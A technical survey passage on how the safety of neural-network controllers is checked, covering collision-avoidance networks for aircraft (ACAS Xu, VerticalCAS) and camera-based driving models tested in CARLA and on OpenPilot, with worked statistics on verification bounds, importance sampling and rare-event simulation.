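Rounding the inputs (quantisation) leaves a finite number of input combinations, so the program only has to run the network on each one, not analyse its neurons. The size of the network therefore hardly matters, but the number of input variables does, because the grid of combinations grows very quickly with each added variable.

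In the most troubling flight Bak and Tran found, the unmanned aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots). An intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots).

| Time | Distance | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 61,462 feet | Clear of conflict |
| 7 seconds | 54,540 feet | Weak right |
| 30 seconds | 31,859 feet | Weak right |
| 54 seconds | 7,604 feet | Strong right |
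| 61 seconds | 254 feet | NMAC |

If both aircraft had flown straight from these starting positions, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, with the intruder crossing behind the unmanned aircraft to its right. The network commanded a right turn for 54 seconds, which turned the unmanned aircraft almost 90 degrees and into the intruder's path.

Other failures had different causes. In one flight, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, so the input jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Christensen and colleagues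 propose avoiding such jumps by giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle.

Many of the failures Bak and Tran found involved a slow aircraft and a much faster intruder. With both speeds fixed at around 200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. They suggest extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft free to turn into danger. They don't report any retrained networks.

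### Why both results can be true

In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, the probability of an NMAC was 1.45 in 10,000, and about 1,451 encounters ended in one. The simulations could not show whether the networks were at fault, because sensor noise or a manoeuvring intruder might have caused any of these NMACs. Bak and Tran removed both and still found collisions, so the networks alone can cause them.

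Their search doesn't show how often this happens. An unmanned aircraft flying at 68 knots will rarely meet an intruder flying at 652. If flights like the one above made up one encounter in 100 million and always ended in an NMAC, they would add an average of 0.1 to the 1,451 NMACs in 10 million encounters, which is too small a change to notice. But a system that steers an aircraft from safety into a collision has a fault worth fixing however rare it is, and random simulation might never have produced that flight.

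The two studies also tested different versions of the system. Bak and Tran analysed the public networks and took the advisory directly from their scores, without the in-flight adjustments. The networks with 1,451 NMACs were smaller and came from the improved training. Bak and Tran also report no flights with the original table, so their results show that the networks are unsafe in some situations, but not whether compression caused the fault or the table has it too.

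### A bound on the collision probability

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. It kept the random behaviour of pilots and intruders, but calculated an upper limit on the NMAC probability for every possible state instead of drawing samples. The test case was VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that gives nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". VerticalCAS uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

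The program divides the possible states into cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it. A probability model describes what the aircraft do next. The intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or keeps its vertical speed, each with probability one third. The pilot responds to an advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The limit for a cell c is

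P(c) = max over a of Σ p_i · max over c′ of P(c′)

Here a runs over the advisories possible in the cell, p_i is the probability of outcome i, and c′ runs over the cells that the aircraft could reach with that advisory and outcome. Cells that contain an NMAC have a limit of 1.

Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With one advisory, the worst cells these outcomes can lead to have limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, so the weighted total is 0.031. With another advisory, the limits are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12, and the total is 0.051. The program uses 0.051 for the whole cell, even if the network gives the second advisory only in one small corner of it.

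This caution adds up over 40 steps, and the first calculation gave a limit of 1, which is useless. The researchers then split cells wherever the possible next cells had very different limits. They tried this first on a smaller version in which the intruder's rate of descent is fixed at 90 feet per second:

| Largest difference allowed before splitting | Cells | Time | Limit on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
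| No splitting | 340,000 | 157 seconds | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, also comparing advisories | 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 0.0268 |

The full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the NMAC probability is below 0.0473 if both aircraft are flying level, and below 0.0605 from any starting state in the model. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

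These limits have no confidence level because the calculation involves no sampling. They are certain for this model, which moves in one-second steps. The 6% limit is not directly comparable with 1.45 in 10,000. Julian and colleagues averaged over encounters, most of which would have ended safely anyway. Katz and colleagues took the worst starting state, assumed that the aircraft will always pass close together horizontally, and modeled a pilot who often makes mistakes. They also calculated the NMAC probability for the table that the networks copy, and it was only slightly lower. Most of the risk therefore comes from the assumptions about the encounter rather than from the compression.

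Early in the project, the analysis also exposed an error in the limits the developers had used when generating the networks. They say they could easily have overlooked it. The method would not work for a controller that uses camera images, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Katz and colleagues followed each encounter for 40 seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) removed this time limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from a set of actions already proved safe indefinitely, then check that the network never chooses an action outside it. For networks that give vertical advisories, they proved safety in some scenarios and, in others, listed all the regions where the check fails. The check gives only a yes or no, so a very unlikely failure counts as much as a common one.

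### Compressing the table without changing its advice

Two groups working in 2026 avoided the errors that come with approximating the table.

Boniol and colleagues store the table as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits that encode the state. Where two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. For example, if the advisory is "clear of conflict" at every distance above some value, a few questions about distance are enough to determine the advisory there, whatever the other quantities are. The order of the questions strongly affects the diagram's size. For one of the five tables, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

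The diagrams shrank each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB while giving the same advisory for every state in the table. The networks are smaller, at about 0.5 MB per table, but the diagrams were faster. On one small embedded computer, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and a network took 514.

The diagrams store only the best advisory, without the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams therefore can't handle several intruders. For the same reason, the diagrams can't be used to average the scores over several possible positions of a single intruder, as ACAS Xu does when its sensor readings are uncertain.

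Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the public networks with the tables. The networks agreed in 92–99% of the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it is a turn. The agreement on turns is far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues found for their large network. Part of the gap may arise because the networks were trained on a different table. Boniol and colleagues used tables with about 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the early table had 24 million.

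The diagrams also make it easy to check the tables against the properties from *Reluplex*, several of which are false for some tables. Boniol and colleagues see this as a discrepancy between the networks and the tables, but the comparison is inexact because *Reluplex* checked some of these properties on only one network, and two others concern scores, which the diagrams don't contain. The two properties about an intruder directly ahead hold for all five tables.

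Christensen and colleagues keep the networks but add a safety net, which is a list of all the states where a network disagrees with the table. The system checks the list first and uses the network only if the current state is not on it. They built safety nets for VerticalCAS and for its counterpart for turns, HorizontalCAS:

| System | Correct without the list | Networks | List | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
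| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks and the list together always match the table at its grid points. In flight, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point.

Christensen and colleagues report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, but the comparison is with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X would need. The simplified tables for these two systems are much smaller, with about 2.2 million and 36 million states. Storing only the best advisory for each state, at one byte each, would take about 2 MB and 36 MB, less than the safety net for each system. They estimate that a more compact list would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB.

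A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the lookup table, because the system counts as correct whenever it agrees with that table. HorizontalCAS would not reveal the kind of collision in the table above either, because both of its aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

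## Steering from camera images in the CARLA simulator

Even a grey image of 64 by 48 pixels has 3,072 numbers, far too many for the cell-by-cell analysis of VerticalCAS. Sampling still works if the simulator can give the network the images a camera would produce. CARLA, an open-source simulator of city streets, generates a new camera image each time the car moves.

Some earlier studies checked hand-written driving programs. For example, *Statistical Model-Checking for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (Barbot, Bérard and colleagues, 2017) tested a C++ controller in a simulated traffic jam. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2019) applied the same kind of statistics to a network that steers from images.

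### A network with uncertain weights

The Oxford team modified PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA developed to steer a car directly from camera images. Their version receives greyscale images from one forward-facing camera and controls only the steering. It divides the steering range, from −1 to 1, into intervals of width 0.1 and assigns each a probability. The car steers according to the most likely interval. If it used the average instead, it could hit a parked car blocking the lane when the network gives left and right equal probability, because the average would be straight ahead.

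A Bayesian network gives each weight (learned number) a probability distribution instead of the single fixed value it has in an ordinary network. The distribution starts out broad and changes with the training data. Drawing one value for every weight produces an ordinary network, and drawing again produces a slightly different one. The drawn networks should mostly agree on images like those from training but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which can serve as a warning. The team kept the image-processing layers fixed and made only the last three or four layers Bayesian.

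Nobody can calculate the exact distribution for such a network, so the team compared three approximations:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates a long sequence of weight settings whose frequencies approach the true distribution.
- Variational inference assumes that each weight follows a bell curve and adjusts the curves to come as close as possible to the true distribution.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the last layers, here about one in ten, each time the network runs.

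### Run safety and decision confidence

The team measured two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability that the car stays safe for a whole run of T steps:

run safety = P(the car is in a safe state at every step from 0 to T)

The other concerns a single image o:

decision confidence = P(|f_w(o) − π(o)| ≤ r)

Here π(o) is the steering command that the car uses, f_w(o) is the command from a network with randomly drawn weights w, and r is a small tolerance. To estimate run safety, the tester simulates many drives and counts the safe ones. To estimate decision confidence, the tester shows one image to many randomly drawn networks and counts how many give a command within r of π(o).

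If 830 of 1,000 drawn networks agree, the decision confidence is about 0.83, but the chance of a crash could still be high or low. All the drawn networks learned from the same drives and share image-processing layers, so they can agree on a mistake. They can also disagree on a wide, empty road where either choice is harmless. Decision confidence has the advantage that the car can calculate it while driving, whereas estimating run safety requires simulating many complete drives beforehand. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tries to connect the two by using images to predict the chance of staying safe.

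For both probabilities, the team fixed the number of samples in advance with the usual sample-size bound. Their safety figures have an error margin of 0.05, which would require 738 samples at 95% confidence, but the paper gives neither the confidence level nor the number of runs. The guarantee for decision confidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only the approximate distribution of the weights, not the true one, and assumes independent draws, although successive draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are correlated.

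### A roundabout in the rain

In one test, the car started about 10 metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit without leaving a marked safe area. The team trained the networks on drives by CARLA's built-in autopilot, all in clear weather at noon, then tested them in other weather too.

| Method | Run safety in training weather | All weathers except rain | All weathers |
|---|---|---|---|
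| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | below 1 | not reported | 0.77 |
| Variational inference | below 1 | not reported | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The differences in the last column are too large for the error margins to explain. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it failed badly in the rain. The figures are consistent with a test in which clear noon, a dim afternoon and rain were equally common, and the method succeeded in 100%, 74% and almost none of the runs, respectively.

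If that is right, the overall figure depends heavily on how often it rains. With rain in a tenth of the runs instead of a third, the run safety of Monte Carlo dropout would be about 0.78. Engineers should therefore keep the results for each kind of weather separate, as with risk ratios for different kinds of aircraft. In these results, Monte Carlo dropout is the better choice for a car that drives only in clear weather, and variational inference is better for one that must drive in weather missing from its training data. The main fault of variational inference was veering into the centre lane of the roundabout.

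Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the fewest assumptions about the weights, but it did not produce the safest car. Michelmore and colleagues attribute its failures to the wide spread of its predictions, which they consider useful for warnings but harmful for steering. They don't report training with any method more than once, so another network trained by the same method might rank differently. They also don't explain what varied between runs in the same weather. They say their method can test changes such as location and sensor noise, but they give no separate safety figures for either.

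They expect Monte Carlo dropout to achieve a perfect score after retraining in all weather conditions. They did not try this, but the measurements show which training data to collect next.

### Stopping when the network is unsure

For the obstacle test, the team placed the car 40 metres from a parked vehicle on a straight road. They first let it drive without any warning system and watched how the networks' uncertainty changed on the way to the obstacle. They then set thresholds for three warnings:

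| Condition | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Decision confidence at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slows down |
| Decision confidence from 0.6 to below 0.7 | Slows down and alerts the operator |
| Decision confidence below 0.6 | Brakes and asks the operator to take over |

Mutual information is high when the sampled networks predict different steering commands, each with fairly high confidence. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018), a forerunner of this work, used uncertainty to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead and found mutual information promising.

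With variational inference in unfamiliar conditions, run safety rose from 0.00 to 0.90, so the warnings prevented about 90% of the collisions. In familiar conditions, run safety was 1.00 and the car never asked the operator to take over, so the warnings did not make the car stop everywhere. The team does not report how often the car stops on an unfamiliar road with nothing in the way. A system that stops at every unfamiliar sight would score well in the obstacle test but would stop needlessly in traffic.

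Engineers would also have to choose the thresholds again after every retraining, because the same image can then produce a different decision confidence.

### When a better driver makes a less safe car

A separate safety monitor, with its own sensors and simple rules, seems to avoid this problem. Engineers could measure once what share of impending crashes the monitor prevents, which is called its coverage, and then estimate

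crashes per km = (crashes per km without the monitor) × (1 − coverage)

for every new version of the driver. This works only if the coverage stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested that assumption at the University of Florence and City, University of London.

Researchers trained a network to drive in CARLA by trial and error and saved five versions during training. A monitor used a laser scanner to track objects ahead and braked if the car came too close to them. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers first recorded every run with the monitor off. If a run ended in a crash, they replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds.

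The fifth version was the safest driver without the monitor, and the second was the next best. With the monitor, their order reversed at every level of traffic:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
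| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Version 5 averaged 0.174 crashes per km, more than the 0.107 an engineer would predict by assuming that the coverage measured with version 2 stayed the same.

Lower coverage alone does not make a car less safe. Suppose a driver causes 80 dangerous situations that the monitor can handle and 20 that it can't. If training removes 60 of those it can handle, coverage falls from 80% to 50%, but the car still has 20 crashes. Crashes increase only if training adds situations that the monitor can't handle. Training did so in this study, since version 5 had more crashes per km than version 2 even with the monitor on.

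Terrosi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. There were at most 600 crashes without the monitor for each version at each level of traffic, if every run ended in a crash. The drop in coverage would then be far too large to be due to chance. The rise in crashes with the monitor is less certain. It averages 13% over the four traffic levels, with an approximate 95% interval from 2% to 26%, which would be wider if some runs reached their destination.

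The study also made the monitor look better than it would be on the road, because the researchers did not let its false alarms trigger the brakes. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, which at ten steps per second means one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. The researchers stress that their car was unrealistically dangerous, and they offer the results as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

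They conclude that engineers must test the driving model and its monitor together after every change to the model. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) follows this approach, testing a driving model together with a newer kind of monitor in closed loop in CARLA. This monitor changes the model's commands only as much as its safety rules require.

### Certifying a driver through a simpler model

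Retesting a whole vehicle after every change is expensive, and an overall crash rate doesn't show which conditions are dangerous. One way to find them is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results of test runs. The surrogate predicts a robustness value from the conditions of a run, such as speed, distance and weather. It is small enough to analyse exhaustively, but engineers also need a bound on its errors.

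Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiVA*, applied this idea to Interfuser, a driving system that ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard. They used nine cases based on five kinds of traffic situation, with up to 12 parameters, eight of which describe the weather. The specification was to stay at least 0.2 metres from the other road users. The procedure works as follows:

1. Simulate about 1,000 randomly chosen sets of conditions and record the smallest distance in each run.
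2. Train a small network, with two layers of 50 neurons, to predict this distance from the conditions.
3. Simulate freshly drawn conditions and find the largest prediction error, λ.
4. Use an exhaustive verification tool to check that the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.2 metres everywhere in the range.
5. If the check fails, add more runs, especially where the predictions were poor, and train again. If it still fails after six rounds, split the range of the most influential parameter in half and repeat the procedure for each half.

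The error bound uses the same reasoning as a test with no failures. If more than 1% of conditions produced an error above some value, 688 random draws would have less than a 0.1% chance of missing them all. With enough fresh runs, the researchers can state with 99.9% confidence that the error exceeds λ in at most 1% of conditions. If the check in step 4 succeeds, they can conclude with the same confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 99% of conditions.

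Two of the nine cases passed this check over their whole range. Three others failed it, but none of their sampled runs broke the distance rule, which is enough to support the same claim of 99% at 99.9% confidence without a surrogate. The researchers found violations in the remaining four cases, which included a car cutting in and another running a red light.

An average case took 390 hours, almost all of it spent on simulation, at two minutes or more per run. Training the surrogate took about two minutes and checking it took three seconds. 688 runs without a violation would take about 23 hours and support the same percentage. The main benefit of the extra computing time is information about which conditions are dangerous. In one pedestrian crossing case, the researchers found 591 violations among 2,933 samples with thin fog or none, compared with 144 among 2,933 with thick fog. They suggest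 that Interfuser drives more cautiously when visibility is poor.

Large prediction errors also helped the researchers find problem runs that a collision test would count as safe. In these runs, Interfuser stopped in the middle of the road because it had detected a red light that was far away or did not exist.

The certificates give only limited assurance. In the emergency braking cases, the speed parameter for the other car ranged only from 2 to 2.5 metres per second (7 to 9 km/h). One crash in every hundred such encounters would also be unacceptable on a real road. In one case where random sampling had found no violations, the researchers searched with a genetic algorithm and found six in 3,150 runs, all outside the part of the range that had passed the surrogate check. The procedure may also test the surrogate up to 42 times per case, counting all rounds and splits. By the union bound,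 this lowers the confidence that every test is right to about 96%.

### Prediction intervals for a lane-keeping network

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) bounds the surrogate's error with a different method, conformal inference, which uses half of the runs to fit the surrogate and the other half to measure its errors. With 100 runs, the method sorts the 50 measured errors and takes the 49th smallest as the margin d. A new run then has at least a 95% chance of falling within d of its prediction. A region counts as safe if its lowest prediction minus d is above zero, and unsafe if its highest prediction plus d is below zero. Otherwise the program splits the region and checks each part.

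One test case was a network that keeps a car in its lane. It receives the car's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to the road, along with their rates of change and accumulated values, but no images. One specification required the angle to stay within twice its largest starting value for 15 seconds, and the program certified the whole range of starting positions. A stricter specification required the sideways distance to fall below a twelfth of its largest starting value within two seconds and stay there. For that specification, the program labelled 77% of the range safe, 22% unsafe and just under 1% unknown.

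The 95% is an average over repeated analyses. For a single surrogate with 50 measured errors, there is about a 28% chance that fewer than 95% of new runs fall within the margin, and about a 3% chance that fewer than 90% do. *QuantiVA* avoids this ambiguity by stating the percentage of conditions and the confidence separately. Splitting adds another problem, because the program keeps testing smaller regions until it can label them, and the 95% isn't adjusted for the repeated attempts.

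In a test of a fighter jet's ground collision avoidance, the program labelled 96% of the range unsafe, which did not match a dense grid of simulations well. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, explain that the surrogate model fitted negative values better than the rest because they were more common. They recommend more runs per region or another type of surrogate. Fitting a surrogate to 100 runs takes only 0.035 seconds, so simulation again takes up most of the computing time. For a car that had to climb out of a valley, the program needed 36,400 runs, 100 for each of 364 regions.

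### Newer driving models

Camera-based driving models have improved greatly since PilotNet, but statistical guarantees for them are still rare. The 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that the public evidence for their safety consists mostly of benchmark scores.

Bench2Drive, a common closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, has 220 official routes, according to *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026). A model that completes 154 of them has a success rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 6 percentage points. Even if it completed all 220, the result would only support a claim that its failure rate is below about 1.4%. The routes are a fixed list that every developer knows, whereas both calculations assume they were drawn at random from the driving conditions of interest.

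The benchmark's driving score is harder to interpret. It measures progress along the route, with deductions for infractions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a leading score of 85.94 for the SimLingo model. A car that makes small mistakes on every route could get that score, and so could one that drives most routes perfectly and crashes early on the others.

### Can rendered images replace real ones?

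A simulator for a camera-driven car has to accurately reproduce both the car's motion and the camera's images. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) shows how to statistically bound errors in the simulated motion. But such a bound is little evidence that the images are accurate, and a network can react to visual details that a person would ignore.

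On the roundabout, a controller that had driven perfectly failed in simulated rain, although the road and the task stayed the same. Real sunshine might differ from CARLA's sunshine by as much as CARLA's rain does, and the Oxford study has no real images to check this. Reducing the images to 64 by 48 grey pixels removes many of the details that rendering gets wrong, but it also removes information that a real driver would need.

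Rendered images are more reliable for comparing networks and finding faults than for predicting crash rates. Interfuser tends to stop far from a red light because of its rules for traffic lights, so it would probably do the same on a real road. It also detected a red light that wasn't there, which could be a fault of the network or of the rendering. Engineers would need real images to tell which.

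Reconstructing scenes from recordings of real streets should narrow the visual gap. *RiskStage* (2026) tested three driving models in closed loop on reconstructions of ten recorded scenes. The images resemble real streets, but whenever the car leaves the recorded path, the simulator has to estimate what the camera would have seen. The sample is also very small, since even success in all ten scenes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

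Driving a real car avoids the problem of rendering, but large samples are very hard to collect. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose AI models steered a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a car park, with up to three attempts each. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt. The attempts were not independent, because each model retained memory of its earlier ones, and two of the four improved materially over their attempts.

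## Estimating rare crashes in driving and racing simulators

Simulators can produce far more drives than a real car can, but once crashes are rare, plain sampling becomes too expensive even there. If a controller crashes with probability p per run, the crash rate measured in n independent runs has a relative standard error of

√((1 − p) / (n · p))

This is the typical error of the estimate, divided by p. Bringing it down to 10% takes about 100/p runs, enough to see about 100 crashes. For a crash probability of one in 100,000, that means 10 million runs, or 19 years on one processor at a minute per run. (About 3/p runs without a crash would support an upper limit of p, but they would give engineers no crashes to learn from.)

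### Reweighting dangerous runs

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing dangerous conditions more often. Let p₀(x) be the probability of the conditions x in the environment model, and let c(x) be 1 if they lead to a crash and 0 if not. The crash probability is

p = Σ p₀(x) · c(x)

Now take any other distribution q. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ q(x) · [p₀(x) / q(x)] · c(x)

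This is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each crash counts with the weight w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x). For n such runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · c(x_i)

The importance sampling estimate is correct on average as long as the sampling distribution q can produce every condition that leads to a crash. The ideal q would produce only those conditions, in proportion to how likely they are. Every weight would then equal the crash probability p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this q requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

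Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 0.1% of runs, 1% of those runs end in a crash, and nothing else causes crashes. The crash probability is then one in 100,000. If a tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs, each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 runs there will be about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 · 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001. Its relative standard error is about 10%, which would take 10 million runs to reach without the extra braking.

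Now suppose that low sun occurs in another 0.1% of runs and also causes a crash in 1% of them, so the true crash probability is 0.00002. The tester hasn't thought of this, and the new distribution produces low sun in only one run in 100,000. In 499 out of 500 analyses, the tester will see no crash caused by the sun and will estimate a probability of about 0.00001, half the true value. The calculated standard error will still be only 10%. In the remaining analysis, one sun crash with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to 0.005, which is 250 times too high. The method is correct on average, but almost every analysis gives an estimate that is too low.

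A sound confidence interval would protect the tester, but it can be too wide to use. The width of an interval from Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the largest possible weight. In the example, a run without hard braking has a weight of about 2, so 20,000 runs give a margin of 0.019, nearly two thousand times the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples. The driving and racing studies below instead report standard errors or check their estimates against very long plain simulations.

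### Highway traffic learned from recordings

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested two neural controllers on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. One drove using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The other steered from camera images with NVIDIA's end-to-end network design and used lidar only to control its speed.

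Each run had six cars, one of them under test. To model the other drivers, the researchers trained several networks to imitate recordings of real highway traffic, then fitted a probability distribution to the 404 learned numbers in each network's last layer. Each run drew a new set of these numbers from the distribution, so the other cars drove differently each time. It also drew new starting positions, directions and speeds.

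The researchers defined failure as a very short time to collision, which is the distance to another car divided by the closing speed. If a car is 30 metres away and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. This is not quite the same as a crash. The researchers measured from the centre of the tested car, so the value stays above zero even when two cars touch. In their example videos, the lowest value was 0.56 seconds in a run with a crash and 0.23 seconds in a run without one. Sideswipes give lower values than front or rear collisions, so a threshold of 0.22 seconds is more likely to catch sideswipes and can miss other crashes.

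To find a good distribution q, the researchers used the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution.
2. Select the most dangerous 1%.
3. Move the distribution towards these runs, using the weights so that likely dangers count for more than unlikely ones.
4. Repeat, then draw a separate sample for the final estimate.

For the camera-based controller, this produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The estimates below are per 100,000 runs, with their standard errors:

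| Time to collision below | Plain sampling, 50,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 seconds | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 seconds | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| 0.24 seconds | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 seconds | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

The cross-entropy estimate is lower in every row, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Because the rows share the same runs, this pattern could still be due to chance. It could also occur if the new distribution rarely produced some kinds of danger, like the low sun in the example. The lidar controller shows a similar gap at 0.19 seconds, where 1.3 million plain runs gave 133 ± 3 per 100,000 and the cross-entropy method gave 108 ± 10.

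The comparison also leaves out the runs used to find q. For the camera-based controller, the search took 20 batches of 1,000 runs. Even with these included, plain sampling would have needed roughly 2.5 to 5 times as many runs to reach the same standard error at 0.22 seconds. For the lidar controller, the search took 100 batches of 5,000 runs, and the final estimate at the strictest threshold had a standard error of 8.9 per million. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have reduced that to about 5 per million. The researchers later found that much smaller batches worked about as well.

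O'Kelly and colleagues report no changes to either controller. They found that the method had learned to create dangerous traffic by boxing in the tested car, making the cars behind it 20% faster, and increasing lane changes and hard braking. They don't rank the two controllers, although their figures suggest a large difference. The lidar controller fell below 0.20 seconds in almost 2 in 1,000 runs, while the camera-based one fell below 0.22 seconds, an easier threshold to cross, in only about 1 in 10,000.

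### OpenPilot in sun and rain

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for highways. OpenPilot combines neural networks that interpret camera images with a model-predictive controller that plans the car's path. By 2019 it was in more than 4,500 cars and had driven over 10 million miles. They connected it to the CARLA simulator and simulated a highway with five other cars, random weather and learned driver behaviour. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

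They used multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If T is the shortest time to collision in a run, and L₁, L₂ and so on are falling thresholds that end at 0.1 seconds, then

P(T < 0.1) = P(T < L₁) · P(T < L₂ | T < L₁) · …

The program first simulates a few hundred random runs and sorts them by T. It discards the safest runs, those with T above a threshold, and replaces them with copies of the others. It then randomly changes the conditions of each copy, accepting changes so that the copies still follow the traffic model but stay below the threshold. The program repeats these steps, lowering the threshold each time, until it reaches 0.1 seconds. If each stage keeps the more dangerous half of the runs, 13 stages can reach an event with a probability of one in 8,192, and no stage has to estimate a small probability.

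With 450 initial runs per analysis, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in 1,000. The researchers then trained another network, a normalising flow, to generate conditions like those of the failures they had found. A normalising flow gives the exact probability of each set of conditions it generates, so the researchers could calculate the weights for importance sampling. Sampling from the flow reduced the variance about a hundredfold for times to collision below one second, even after counting the runs used for splitting.

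OpenPilot failed in about one of every 10,000 runs. A run covers about 200 metres at 20 metres per second, so this is roughly one failure per 1,250 miles. A plain simulation of 160,000 runs gave a similar rate. The whole comparison took about 40,000 simulated miles.

We can't take the simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles as a crash rate for real cars. At that rate, OpenPilot's 10 million real miles would have included about 8,000 failures, yet the researchers knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Real drivers take over when something goes wrong, and most of the real cars also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time. The simulation also placed other cars nearby in every run.

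The failures were more useful to engineers. They fell into four groups, which combined direct sunlight or rain with a small or large difference in speed between the cars. Failures in rain were typically about twice as likely as those in sunlight. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the image-processing network's output correctly showed high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner didn't allow enough for this uncertainty and accelerated into that car. Testing the network or the planner alone would not have revealed the fault. Norden and colleagues recommend better vision in bad weather and more cautious planning when the network is uncertain, but they don't report that Comma AI made these changes.

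They had also made OpenPilot's control programs run in a fixed order so that a simulation would give the same result each time. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) describes a later CARLA test with simulated radar, in which the same starting state only sometimes led to a collision. For such a system, a failure found once may not happen again, and testers have to include the system's own randomness in the estimate.

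### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

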